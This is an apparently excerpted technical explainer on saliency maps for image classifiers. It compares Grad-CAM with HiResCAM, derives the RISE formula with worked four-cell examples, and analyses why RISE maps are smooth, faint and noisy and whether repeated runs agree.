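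A Grad-CAM map can highlight a spot beside the pixels that caused the response, because each cell responds to an area of the image larger than the block it covers on the map. Suppose a filter in VGG16 detects dogs' heads and responds most strongly at a cell over the cheek. The nose and ears, 40 pixels away, may have produced most of that response, but Grad-CAM highlights the cheek. The map alone therefore doesn't show that the network relied on the cheek's fur. Covering the cheek and running the network again would show whether it mattered.

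ResNet50 can also have a fixed offset. From Araujo and colleagues' figures, the receptive field of the cell in column $u$, counting from 0, is centred on pixel $32u + 2$. A program that centres each cell's colour on its block puts it at $32u + 15.5$, so the colour is 13.5 pixels too far to the right and, by the same calculation, 13.5 pixels too low. The offset comes from how the layers pad the edges of their input, so it can be slightly different in other versions of ResNet50. In VGG16 both centres are at $16u + 7.5$, so the colour is centred on the receptive field.

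### Averaging the gradients

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified an error that would remain even with tiny cells and narrow receptive fields. It arises because Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight, the average gradient. In some networks, a filter's response counts for a class in one part of the image and against it in another. For example, blue at the top of a picture might favour "airplane", while blue at the bottom might count against it. A single weight can't represent this difference because it can only strengthen, weaken or reverse the whole feature map.

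Suppose a layer has one feature map, $A$, and a single linear layer computes the score from it with a separate weight for each cell:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The upper left cell contributes $4 \times 3 = 12$ to the score, and the lower right cell contributes $4 \times (-1) = -4$. The gradient at each cell is equal to its weight, so the average gradient is $(3 + 0 + 0 - 1)/4 = 0.5$, and the Grad-CAM map is

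$$0.5 \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both cells are equally bright, so the map marks the lower right cell as evidence for the class even though it lowered the score. ReLU is supposed to remove evidence against the class, but it leaves this cell unchanged because its value has already become positive.

Averaging the weights can also hide a cell that raises the score. If the weight of -1 were -5 instead, the average would be -0.5, both cells would be -2, and ReLU would leave an empty map, even though the upper left cell still adds 12 to the score. A real layer has hundreds of feature maps, whose errors may cancel or add up, so the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

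### HiResCAM and its guarantee

The remedy that Draelos and Carin propose is to leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM (high-resolution class activation mapping), multiplies the value of each cell by the gradient at that same cell and then adds up the feature maps:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \, A^k_{ij}.$$

HiResCAM then applies ReLU and rescaling, as Grad-CAM does. In the example, the values before ReLU are 12 in the upper left cell and -4 in the lower right, so only the upper left cell is bright afterward. The name is a little misleading, because a HiResCAM map has the same number of cells as a Grad-CAM map from the same layer, and upsampling widens them by the same amount.

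HiResCAM comes with a guarantee if two conditions hold: the user applies it to the last convolutional layer, and only one linear layer stands between that layer and the scores. Such a network computes

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{k,i,j} w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij},$$

where $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ is the weight that class $c$ gives to one cell of feature map $k$. The gradient at the cell is that weight. HiResCAM's values are therefore the terms that the network itself adds up, grouped by position, and together they equal the score minus the constant $b_c$. Before ReLU, a cell is positive exactly when its responses raise the score compared with having no response there.

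Draelos and Carin note that the proof no longer applies if the network has more layers after the feature maps, as VGG16 does with three, or if the map is computed at an earlier convolutional layer. They know of no gradient-based method that is reliably specific to a class and has such a guarantee for every network. For sensitive uses, they recommend choosing a network that meets the proof's conditions.

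### Where the objection lapses

The two methods give the same map in many common networks, those with global average pooling and one linear layer after the last feature maps. In these networks Grad-CAM equals CAM, and averaging changes nothing. Draelos and Carin prove this and list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples. An ordinary Grad-CAM map from the last layer of ResNet50 therefore has no averaging error, though the coarse grid and wide receptive fields remain.

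The maps are the same whenever the pooling comes directly after the chosen layer, regardless of the layers that follow. Those later layers receive only the average of each feature map, and raising any cell by the same amount changes that average equally. Adding a second linear layer would remove the guarantee but would not make the maps differ.

This probably explains a result in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which compared the two methods on MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, and found the heatmaps strikingly similar. MobileNetV2 in its standard form pools its last feature maps, which is enough to make the two methods' heatmaps identical on a grid of any size. The paper attributes the similarity to the small 7 by 7 grid, but a small grid without pooling would not be enough to make the heatmaps identical, as the 2 by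 2 example shows.

### How much the maps differ in experiments

To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build networks for which the methods could produce different maps. They took a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, removed the global average pooling, and added a new convolutional layer and one linear layer. They trained both on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlines of objects in 20 classes, and made maps for its 1,449 validation images.

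They first measured the distance between each map and the contributions the network had added up, taking the square root of the summed squared differences. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both in the ResNet variant. HiResCAM's was 0 in every class, which follows from the proof because the reference is the HiResCAM map itself. The experiment therefore adds only the size of Grad-CAM's error. The distances have no natural unit, so a reader can't use them to judge how often a Grad-CAM map would mislead.

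Draelos and Carin then compared the maps with the object outlines using intersection over union, which is the area a map and an outline share divided by the total area they cover together. Grad-CAM, the less faithful method, matched the objects slightly better. With the ResNet variant it scored 31.8% against 29.1%, and with the DenseNet variant 29.4% against 28.9%. They suspect that averaging spreads the colour beyond what the network used, and that the spread happens to cover more of the object.

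To check whether people see this spread, they showed 42 workers on Mechanical Turk pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class, all from the ResNet variant. The workers didn't know which method had made which map, and five of them answered each question about each pair. The table shows the percentages of answers favouring Grad-CAM and HiResCAM for four of the classes. In the remaining answers, the workers judged the maps equal.

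| Class | Bigger (Grad-CAM / HiResCAM) | Smoother or rounder | More focused on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 71 / 14 | 52 / 38 | 53 / 26 |
| TV monitor | 50 / 30 | 80 / 20 | 60 / 20 |
| Bus | 44 / 38 | 47 / 27 | 38 / 47 |
| Potted plant | 22 / 68 | 50 / 40 | 40 / 45 |

More workers called the Grad-CAM map smoother in all 20 classes, bigger in 16 and more focused on the object in 18. Each class had only about a dozen pairs, so the results for single classes are rough, but the overall direction is clear. Both methods used the same grid and upsampling, so the difference in smoothness must come from the averaging. In networks without global average pooling, some of a Grad-CAM map's smoothness therefore comes from its weights, not its resolution.

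The potted plants are an exception. In one example, the Grad-CAM map marked only the plant, while the HiResCAM map showed that the network had also used other parts of the picture. Averaging hid this, so a developer checking whether the classifier relied on the background would have missed it.

Draelos and Carin found the opposite mistake when they applied both methods to AxialNet, a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM made it seem that the network had used the heart and the body wall. Their companion paper, *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021), proves that HiResCAM's guarantee holds for AxialNet, so there is a reason beyond plausibility to trust the lung map. The examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, though, and don't show how common it is.

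### What the blocked strip adds

Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a VGG16 variant that cannot use the bottom 54 rows of pixels, which allows a test that doesn't treat HiResCAM as the standard of truth. They made two sets of 100 images, with each image showing one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blocked strip. One set joined pieces of real photographs, and the other came from an image generator. Their score is the norm of the map inside the strip (the square root of the sum of its squared values) divided by the norm of the whole map. A uniform map would score 49%.

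Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the joined photographs and 21.6% on the generated images. Six related methods scored between 18.5% and 55.8%, including some that find their weights by masking instead of using gradients. HiResCAM scored exactly 0. It multiplies each cell by its gradient, which is zero if the cell cannot affect the class score, so it removes such cells in any network. The result therefore doesn't depend on HiResCAM's guarantee, which doesn't apply to this network because several layers follow its last feature maps.

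Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that in a small network with random weights, Grad-CAM's values in a blocked region are positive on average. This is because random weights make the total at a cell as likely to be positive as negative, and ReLU keeps only the positive totals. The proof has little bearing on trained networks, so the evidence for those comes mainly from the measurements above.

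But HiResCAM had a different fault on the same network, caused by the cells' wide receptive fields. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had cut the connections from the lower 9 of the 14 rows of cells. The blocks of the remaining 5 rows cover only the top 80 rows of pixels, and upsampling extends their colour to row 88, so the map was always blank over the lower 61% of the image. Yet the receptive fields of those 5 rows of cells reach down to row 170. Pixels in rows 89 to 170 could therefore change the prediction, but any influence they had appeared higher up on the map, over a different part of the image.

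HiResCAM's guarantee therefore applies to cells, not pixels. It identifies the cells that raised the score, but upsampling then overlays them on the photograph as if each had responded only to nearby pixels. This network is an extreme case because its designers cut off more than half the grid, but in every convolutional network with large receptive fields, a cell can respond to pixels far from where the map shows it.

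### Small objects and detectors

Removing the average may matter most when an image contains many small objects. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of aerial wildlife monitoring, used HiResCAM and a related method instead of Grad-CAM because the animals are often small, faint or partly hidden. A detector gives each animal its own score, which depends mainly on the cells near that animal. Averaging would apply one set of weights to the whole image, so a map for one detection could also highlight every other animal that activates the same filters. HiResCAM avoids this problem, but it doesn't make the cells smaller, so even an animal 10 pixels long gets a patch at least one cell wide.

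When a published map marks the wrong object, the cause is often hard to establish. Morbidelli and colleagues trained a network to recognise patterns of defects on silicon wafers and tested it on a wafer with both a scratch and a fingerprint-like pattern. The Grad-CAM map for "scratch" mostly marked the fingerprint. Coarseness alone probably doesn't explain this, because the images were 128 pixels wide and the grid was 12 by 12, which put the cells only about 11 pixels apart. Two fully connected layers followed the convolutions, so averaging the gradients could have moved the colour. Wide receptive fields could also have moved it, or the network may have used the fingerprint as evidence for a scratch. A HiResCAM map from the same layer would show whether averaging was responsible, and erasing the fingerprint from the image would show whether the network had relied on it.

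## Computing a RISE map

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) hides about half of an image at a time, using thousands of random patterns, and scores each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible.

### Making the masks and the map

A mask is an array with one value from 0 to 1 for each pixel. Multiplying the image by the mask leaves a pixel unchanged where the value is 1, removes it where the value is 0, and dims it in between.

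To make a mask for a 224 by 224 image, Petsiuk and colleagues start with a 7 by 7 grid and set each cell to 1 with probability $p = 0.5$ and otherwise to 0. They then enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which makes each cell about 37 pixels wide and the transitions between 1 and 0 gradual. Finally, they cut out a 224 by 224 window, shifted at random by up to 32 pixels in each direction. The shift moves the cell boundaries from mask to mask, so the peak of a RISE map can fall anywhere, unlike that of a Grad-CAM map.

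The program multiplies the image by each mask, runs the network on the masked image, and records the probability of the class. It then averages the masks, weighting each by the probability recorded for it, and divides the result by the mean mask. If the probability of "dog" is 0.9 with one mask and 0.1 with another, the first mask adds nine times as much to the map at the pixels it leaves visible.

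### From the definition to the formula

The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the model's expected output over all masks that leave the pixel visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big].$$

Here $I$ is the image, $M$ is a random mask, $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and $f$ is the model's output for the class. If masks contain only zeros and ones, this is an average over the masks that show the pixel, with likelier masks counting for more. Write $q_m$ for the probability of drawing a particular mask $m$. Since $m(\lambda)$ is 1 for a mask that shows the pixel and 0 for one that hides it, multiplying by $m(\lambda)$ drops the masks that hide it:

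$$S(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_m q_m \, m(\lambda) \, f(I \odot m)}{\sum_m q_m \, m(\lambda)}.$$

The denominator is the probability that the pixel is visible, which is also the mean mask value at the pixel, $\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]$.

A 7 by 7 grid has $2^{49}$ patterns, or about 563 trillion, which is far too many to run. RISE therefore draws $N$ masks at random and replaces the numerator with an average over them:

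$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N \, \mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i) \, M_i(\lambda).$$

Without the division by the mean mask, a model that always outputs 1 would give every pixel a score of about 0.5, because each pixel is visible only half the time. The mean mask has the same value at every pixel, so the division changes the scale of the map but not its pattern. Jia and colleagues leave the division out of their formula.

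Covert and colleagues point out that the formula matches the definition exactly only if every mask value is zero or one. Interpolated masks also contain values in between. A mask that dims a pixel to 0.3 of its value still adds 0.3 times the class probability to that pixel's total, so the result is an average weighted by how much of the pixel each mask shows.

### Two examples with four cells

With four cells, each visible with probability 0.5, and no upsampling, there are 16 equally likely masks, so the scores can be computed exactly. Suppose two models have outputs that depend only on cells 1 and 2. The first outputs 1 when both cells are visible, and the second outputs 1 when at least one is. Each outputs 0 otherwise.

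| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Number of masks | Output if both are needed | Output if either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Visible | Hidden | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden | Visible | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Eight masks show cell 1. The first model outputs 1 for four of them, so cell 1 scores 4/8 = 0.5, and so does cell 2. Eight masks show cell 3, but only two of those show both cell 1 and cell 2, so cell 3 scores 2/8 = 0.25, and so does cell 4.

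The second model outputs 1 for every mask that shows cell 1 or cell 2, so both cells score 1. It also outputs 1 for six of the eight masks that show cell 3 and six of the eight that show cell 4, so those cells each score 0.75.

Cells 3 and 4 have no effect on either model's output, so each scores the model's average output over all masks, which is 4/16 for the first model and 12/16 for the second. A cell that scores below this average is evidence against the class. For example, if a third model outputs 0 when cell 3 is visible and 1 when it is hidden, cell 3 scores 0 and the other three cells, which have no effect, score 0.5. The darkest blue in a RISE map can therefore mark a region that lowered the probability, while regions that made no difference appear in a mid-scale colour.

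Redundant evidence lowers the relative contrast. The relevant cells score twice as high as the irrelevant ones when the model needs both, but only a third higher when either suffices. The absolute difference is 0.25 in both cases, so the maps are identical after rescaling to run from 0 to 1 and don't show whether the model needs both cells or only one. More redundancy shrinks the absolute difference too. If any one of three cells suffices, those cells score 1 and the fourth scores 0.875.

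Occlusion, which hides one patch at a time, would miss the redundant evidence. Hiding only cell 1 leaves the second model's output at 1 because cell 2 is still visible, and hiding only cell 2 has the same result, so both cells would appear irrelevant. RISE detects them because some of its masks hide both at once.

### Giving irrelevant pixels a score of zero

The score of an irrelevant pixel varies from image to image, which makes it hard to choose a threshold for importance. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, found that the values of one RISE map ran from 0.016 to 0.023 and those of another from 0.375 to 0.550. Their remedy is to subtract the average output when the pixel is hidden:

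$$D(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 0\big].$$

An irrelevant pixel now scores 0, and a negative score means that showing the pixel lowered the output. In the four-cell examples, cell 1 scores 0.5 - 0 = 0.5 for the first model and 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 for the second. When every subset of cells is equally likely, this difference is the Banzhaf value from game theory. Covert and colleagues observe that RISE computes only its first term, the average output when the pixel is shown.

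The correction requires no extra runs of the network. The average output over all masks, $\bar f$, is $p$ times the average with the pixel visible plus $1 - p$ times the average with it hidden. Rearranging gives

$$D(\lambda) = \frac{S(\lambda) - \bar f}{1 - p}.$$

This correction subtracts the same number from every pixel and divides by a constant, so the corrected map has the same pattern as the original. The two maps look identical if each is stretched to fill the colour scale. The benefit appears only if the colour scale keeps zero fixed, for example with red for positive values and blue for negative ones. Some software, such as xaitk-saliency's *RISEStack*, applies the correction by default, so its values are not comparable with those from the original formula.

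### Grid, visibility and number of masks

Petsiuk and colleagues give two main reasons for drawing coarse masks instead of hiding each pixel independently. The first is that coarse masks need fewer samples. A single pixel usually has very little effect on the output, so its effect would be much harder to detect than that of a cell covering more than 1,300 pixels. Hiding pixels independently would also allow $2^{50{,}176}$ masks, but that number doesn't determine how many samples are needed, because the error of a random average depends on how much the outputs vary.

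The second reason is that interpolated masks don't add sharp artificial edges to the image. Hiding pixels independently would cover the image in fine speckle, and small changes in pixel values sometimes change a network's output a lot. A drop in probability might therefore come from the speckle rather than from the missing part of the image. However, coarse, smooth masks also make the map blurry.

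The RISE paper used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and chose these numbers by experiment. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, criticize the paper for not justifying its settings and show that the settings matter. They tried grids from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 on two photographs of dogs, and the finer grids gave more distinct bright spots on the individual dogs.

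The best visibility $p$ depends on how the network combines evidence. In the example where either cell suffices, lowering $p$ to 0.1 leaves the relevant cells at 1 and reduces the irrelevant ones from 0.75 to 0.19, so the absolute difference grows from 0.25 to 0.81. If both cells must be visible, the scores fall to 0.1 and 0.01, and the difference shrinks from 0.25 to 0.09. On a goldfish photograph, Brunke and colleagues found that three runs with $p = 0.5$ still disagreed after 32,768 masks each, whereas three runs with $p = 0.1$ agreed. Redundant evidence might explain this, but they didn't investigate the cause.

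Software packages also have different defaults. Xplique uses 4,000 masks, a 7 by 7 grid and a visibility of 0.5. DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image* sets 1,000 masks and an 8 by 8 grid, and tunes the visibility automatically. Two people could therefore run RISE on the same image and network and get noticeably different maps. Innani and colleagues recommend that papers report the number, size and stride of the masks.

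### What replaces the hidden pixels

The fill, or baseline, is the colour or picture that replaces hidden pixels. RISE multiplies hidden pixels by 0. In many programs this turns them a dull grey rather than black, because the program subtracts the average colour of the training images before RISE applies its masks, and 0 then stands for that average.

Brunke and colleagues found that changing the fill could completely change the map, even though the fill is meant to be neutral. They compared the average colour with black, mid-grey, white and a blurred copy of the image, using 16,384 masks per map. In a photograph of a bird, RISE highlighted the left wing with one fill and the feet with another. They kept only images for which repeated runs gave similar maps, so random variation is unlikely to be the main cause of these differences. A RISE map therefore shows which parts of the image mattered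 relative to a particular fill, and a description of the method is incomplete unless it names that fill.

Hatakeyama and colleagues exploit this dependence in a variant called MC-RISE, which uses several colours to hide cells and makes a separate map for each colour. On a photograph of a stop sign, only the map for red had high values around the edge of the sign. This gives some information about which feature mattered, whereas an ordinary RISE map would show only its location.

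### Cost

Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but RISE needs a forward pass for every mask. At 8,000 masks per image, explaining 1,000 images takes 8 million forward passes.

Running many masked images at once on a graphics processor makes RISE faster, but its computation time can still limit what researchers test. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks. They cut one of their faithfulness tests from the default 100 runs per image to 20 to keep the comparison manageable with slow methods such as RISE. RISE also takes longer on larger networks. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) reports 2.82 seconds per image for ResNet18 and 10.34 seconds for the much deeper ResNet101.

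The gap in computation between RISE and Grad-CAM narrows when a user wants maps for many classes. Each RISE run returns the probabilities of all classes, so the same set of runs can produce a map for every class, whereas Grad-CAM needs a new backward pass for each one.

### Captions and object detectors

RISE can explain any model that returns a number for each masked image. For a captioning model, Petsiuk and colleagues used the probability of the next word, given the image and the words before it, as this number. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", they made separate maps for "horse" and "carriage".

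An object detector is harder to explain because it returns many candidate boxes, and these change from mask to mask. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020), a version called D-RISE compares every candidate with the detection to be explained. It multiplies the overlap between the two boxes by the similarity of their class probabilities and by the detector's confidence that the candidate box contains any object. If these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. The highest product among the candidates becomes the mask's weight, in place of the class probability.

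Most of the D-RISE maps used 5,000 masks with a 16 by 16 grid. Explaining all the detections in one image took about 70 seconds with the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. D-RISE can also make a map for an object that the detector missed, because a user can draw the box and choose the class by hand.

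## Why a RISE map is smooth, faint and noisy

RISE maps are smooth because every mask is smooth. They are faint because irrelevant pixels get credit when a mask shows them alongside relevant ones, and they are noisy because the program tries only a few thousand masks. The published algorithm is simple enough that the size of each effect can be calculated.

### How far one pixel spreads

Suppose the network's output depends on a single decisive pixel $\mu$ and rises in proportion to how much of it the mask shows:

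$$f = a + b\,M(\mu).$$

Here $a$ is the output when the pixel is hidden, and $b$ is how much the output rises when it is fully visible. RISE gives each pixel $\lambda$ the expected value of $f \, M(\lambda)$, divided by the mean mask value $p$. Substituting for $f$ gives

$$S(\lambda) = a + \frac{b}{p}\,\mathbb{E}[M(\mu)\,M(\lambda)] = a + bp + \frac{b}{p}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(M(\mu), M(\lambda)\big).$$

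The covariance measures how strongly two pixels' mask values vary together. It is zero for pixels far apart, because separate random cells control them. Neighbouring pixels are usually visible or hidden together, so a pixel next to the decisive one gets a high score even if it has no effect on the network's output.

Bilinear interpolation weights the cells around each pixel in the shape of a tent, and two pixels have related mask values only if their tents overlap. If the random shift is spread evenly over one cell, the covariance for pixels $x$ apart horizontally and $y$ apart vertically is

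$$\mathrm{Cov} = p(1-p)\,B(x/g)\,B(y/g),$$

where $g$ is the width of a mask cell and $B$ is the overlap of two tents:

$$B(t) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{2}{3} - t^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}|t|^3 & |t| \le 1 \\ \tfrac{1}{6}(2-|t|)^3 & 1 \le |t| \le 2 \\ 0 & |t| \ge 2. \end{cases}$$

This is a smooth bump that reaches two cells in each direction and is 1.44 cells wide at half its height. In Petsiuk and colleagues' setup, a cell is about 37 pixels wide and the random shift covers most of that width, so the formula should be a close approximation except near the image edges. The table shows the result for $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $p = 0.5$.

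| Horizontal distance from the decisive pixel | Score | After rescaling to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 18 pixels | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 37 pixels | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 55 pixels | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 73 pixels or more | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A single decisive pixel therefore becomes an almost circular spot, 53 pixels wide at half height. About 2,200 pixels are above half height, compared with about 630 for a single active cell in a Grad-CAM map on a 7 by 7 grid.

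If the output is a sum of contributions from many pixels, the expected map is the sum of their bumps, a blurred copy of the true contributions. Two equally important pixels in the same row merge into one peak if they are less than 49 pixels apart. The RISE map has a clear dip between them at 64 pixels, the smallest distance at which a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map can separate two bright cells.

Real networks don't respond in such a simple way, but their RISE maps are smooth too. Every map is a weighted sum of masks, and no mask goes from 0 to 1 in less than 37 pixels, so the map can't contain a sharp edge even if the network relies on one.

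### Why the contrast is low

In the example, the decisive pixel completely controls the output but scores only 0.72, while pixels that do nothing score 0.5, the average output. With hard-edged masks, the decisive pixel would score 1. Interpolation lowers its score because few masks show the pixel at exactly 0 or 1, and a mask that shows it at, say, 60% brightness usually shows its neighbours at similar brightness. Smoothing therefore removes more than half of the contrast, reducing it from 0.5 to 0.22.

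The contrast also depends on the visibility $p$. The decisive pixel scores 0.50 against a background of 0.10 when $p = 0.1$, but 0.94 against 0.90 when $p = 0.9$. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, a master's thesis on RISE, shows this with a picture of a dog and a cat. As $p$ rose to 0.9, the score of a cell with no relevant content approached that of the dog's cell. Sakowicz calls this saliency misattribution and expects it to diminish as the number of masks grows. This is only partly right, because more masks remove the random part of the background but not the level $a + bp$, which belongs to the expected map.

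High visibility can also make useful evidence look harmful. In one of Sakowicz's examples, a photograph of a bull mastiff, the map made with a high $p$ had its lowest values around the dog's eyes and snout. Those features also raised the probabilities of other short-faced breeds, such as pug and Shih-Tzu. Showing the face therefore lowered the probability of "bull mastiff" when enough of the rest of the dog was already visible. Maps made with a low $p$ did not have this patch of low values.

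As with Grad-CAM, rescaling the colours hides how faint a map is. A map whose values ranged only from 0.500 to 0.502 would look as vivid as the one in the example.

### How large the random error is

RISE estimates an average from $N$ random masks. The typical error at a pixel is

$$\frac{\mathrm{sd}\big[f \, M(\lambda)\big]}{p\sqrt{N}},$$

where sd is the standard deviation from mask to mask. For a pixel far from the decisive one in the example, the standard deviation is 0.26. With 8,000 masks, the number used for ResNet50 in the RISE paper, the error is $0.26 / (0.5 \times 89.4)$, or about 0.006.

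This error is small compared with the decisive pixel's bump, which is 0.22 high. But a second pixel with 2% of the decisive pixel's effect would produce a bump only 0.004 high, too small to distinguish from the noise. Some of the error shifts the whole map equally and doesn't hide the bump, but the part that differs between pixels is still about 0.0045. Halving that part takes four times as many masks, so RISE would need about 200,000 masks to make the second bump five times as high as the error.

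The noise in a RISE map is also hard to recognise because it is as smooth as the masks, not grainy as viewers may expect. It forms soft patches about as wide as the spot around a decisive pixel, so viewers can't reliably tell a weak feature from noise in a single map. They can by running RISE again with new masks, because the patches caused by noise move.

Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE sometimes gives noisy maps because of sampling, especially when a picture contains objects of different sizes. Their appendix shows failure cases in which the map highlighted the important features but also the background. They attribute these failures partly to the limited number of masks.

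### Noise from uneven coverage

Much of the error comes from chance differences in how often the masks show each pixel. The formula divides by the expected mask value, 0.5, but the average over the masks drawn differs slightly from pixel to pixel. If a network outputs 1 whatever the masks hide, the correct map is flat. With 8,000 masks, however, the average mask value at a pixel typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.004, so the pixel's score differs from 1 by about 0.007. Rescaling then stretches this meaningless variation across the whole color range, from blue to red.

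A network comes close to this case when it is confident and the image contains redundant evidence. One example may be the goldfish photograph on which three runs still disagreed after 32,768 masks. Brunke and colleagues suggest that at least one of the several fish was visible in nearly every masked image, so the probability of "goldfish" was nearly always high.

A small calculation supports their explanation. Suppose an image has five fish, each filling one cell, and a network outputs 1 if any fish is visible and 0 otherwise. At $p = 0.5$, the output is 1 for 97% of masks, so each fish scores 1 and the background scores 0.97. This difference of 0.03 is about six times the random variation between background pixels with 32,768 masks, but less than three times with 8,000. At $p = 0.1$, the output is 1 for only 41% of masks, and the difference grows to 0.59, more than 50 times the random variation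 with 32,768 masks. In the experiment, even the runs at $p = 0.1$ agreed only as the number of masks approached 32,768.

Brunke and colleagues also tried values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 with grids of 5, 7, 9 and 11 cells a side on the goldfish photograph. Only maps with $p$ below 0.5 met their standard for agreement, and even those maps varied with the settings.

### Why a finer grid needs more masks

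The width of the bump is proportional to the width of a mask cell, so a finer grid gives a sharper map. But a smaller cell usually covers less of the evidence, so hiding that cell changes the output less.

The next table is for a model whose output equals the average visibility of a square object 112 pixels wide, half the width of the image. It shows the height of the map at the object's centre, relative to the background. The last column is the number of masks needed for this height to be five times the random variation between background pixels.

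| Grid | Width of a single point (pixels) | Height at the object's centre | Masks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 53 | 0.053 | about 1,000 |
| 14 × 14 | 25 | 0.012 | about 20,000 |
| 28 × 28 | 12 | 0.003 | about 370,000 |

Each step roughly halves the width of a cell, so a cell covers about a quarter as much area and the height falls by a similar factor. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of masks, so making up for a fourfold loss of height takes about 16 times as many masks. Fewer extra masks are needed if the network relies on a small detail, because one cell can still hide all of it.

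Sakowicz similarly found in practice that about 300 masks were usually enough for a coarse grid, while a fine one could need thousands or tens of thousands. Grids with more than 12 cells a side gave noisy maps unless the number of masks exceeded 10,000.

Finer grids also split objects more often. If the network needs the whole head and the head spans four cells, only one mask in 16 shows all of it at $p = 0.5$. Sakowicz calls this effect feature slicing and demonstrates it on another goldfish photograph. When Sakowicz drew the cells by hand so that each fish had its own, one fish scored highest. With the same picture and network, a new boundary through that fish lowered its score, and a different fish scored highest. The random shift in RISE reduces this problem.

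The simple calculation doesn't predict every case. When Brunke and colleagues tested two dog photographs, finer grids made independent runs disagree more for the Yorkshire terriers but less for the pugs. They found no link between the best grid and object size. A user therefore has to try several grids and check whether independent runs agree for each, which multiplies an already large number of runs.

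### Do repeated runs agree?

The largest number of failures comes from Brunke and colleagues' main test, in which they ran RISE on ResNet-50 three times for each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. Each run used a new set of 32,768 masks, four times the number in the RISE paper, and they kept that paper's other settings. The three maps agreed for only 389 of the photographs.

This result depends heavily on what counts as agreement. Brunke and colleagues counted two maps as agreeing if the Euclidean distance between their pixel values was below 2,000. They chose this threshold because it was the peak of the histogram of distances for 1,000 photographs, then checked by eye that it gave good results. But a histogram's peak normally has many cases on both sides, and if the histogram has a long tail of large distances, as such histograms often do, more than half of the photographs will fail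 wherever the peak is. It would have been better to find the distance at which a viewer would draw different conclusions from the two maps.

The threshold may also be strict. Over the 50,176 pixels of an image, a distance of 2,000 corresponds to a typical difference of 8.9 per pixel. Scores calculated from probabilities can't exceed 2 when $p = 0.5$, so the maps must have been on a larger scale. If this was the usual image scale of 0 to 255, the typical difference is 3.5% of the range, which many viewers would hardly notice. The goldfish photograph shows that some maps remain unstable after 32,768 masks, but the figure of 389 is weak evidence for how many.

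Sakowicz obtained a far more favourable result with the original settings for ResNet50. The thesis compared three RISE maps for each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using 8,000 masks per map. Their average structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, was 0.9996 out of 1. However, this measure seems to overstate how similar RISE maps are. In an experiment on 200 photographs, maps made with only 100 masks scored about 0.96. Structural similarity includes small constants that prevent division by zero, and these can push the score towards 1 when both maps are faint.

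Rank correlation, which ignores the scale of the map, is more informative here. For 7 by 7 grids and 50,000 masks, Sakowicz reports average rank correlations of at least 0.994 between independent maps. RISE can therefore produce a stable ranking of pixels, but this took more than six times the usual number of masks.

Petsiuk and colleagues had offered different evidence of stability. They measured how often the brightest point of a map lay on the right object, and the result varied by less than one percentage point across three runs. But each figure is an average over a collection of photographs, so an error in one map can cancel an error in another. The small variation therefore doesn't show that a user who runs RISE twice on the same photograph will get the same map.

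*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) applied RISE to Aurora, a weather-forecasting network, using masks with 18 by 36 cells. The average correlation between maps from two independent sets of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024.

These two figures fit the square-root rule closely. A correlation of 0.06 means the noise in the map has about 16 times the variance of the signal. With 32 times as many masks, the noise variance should be 32 times smaller, which gives an expected correlation of 0.67. By the same rule, a correlation of 0.95 would take about 9,000 masks. Koprolin and colleagues also report that the correlation of the map with itself rose from 0.30 to 1.00. However, they appear to have compared each unfinished map with the final one, in which case the correlation would reach 1.00 even if the final map were still noisy.

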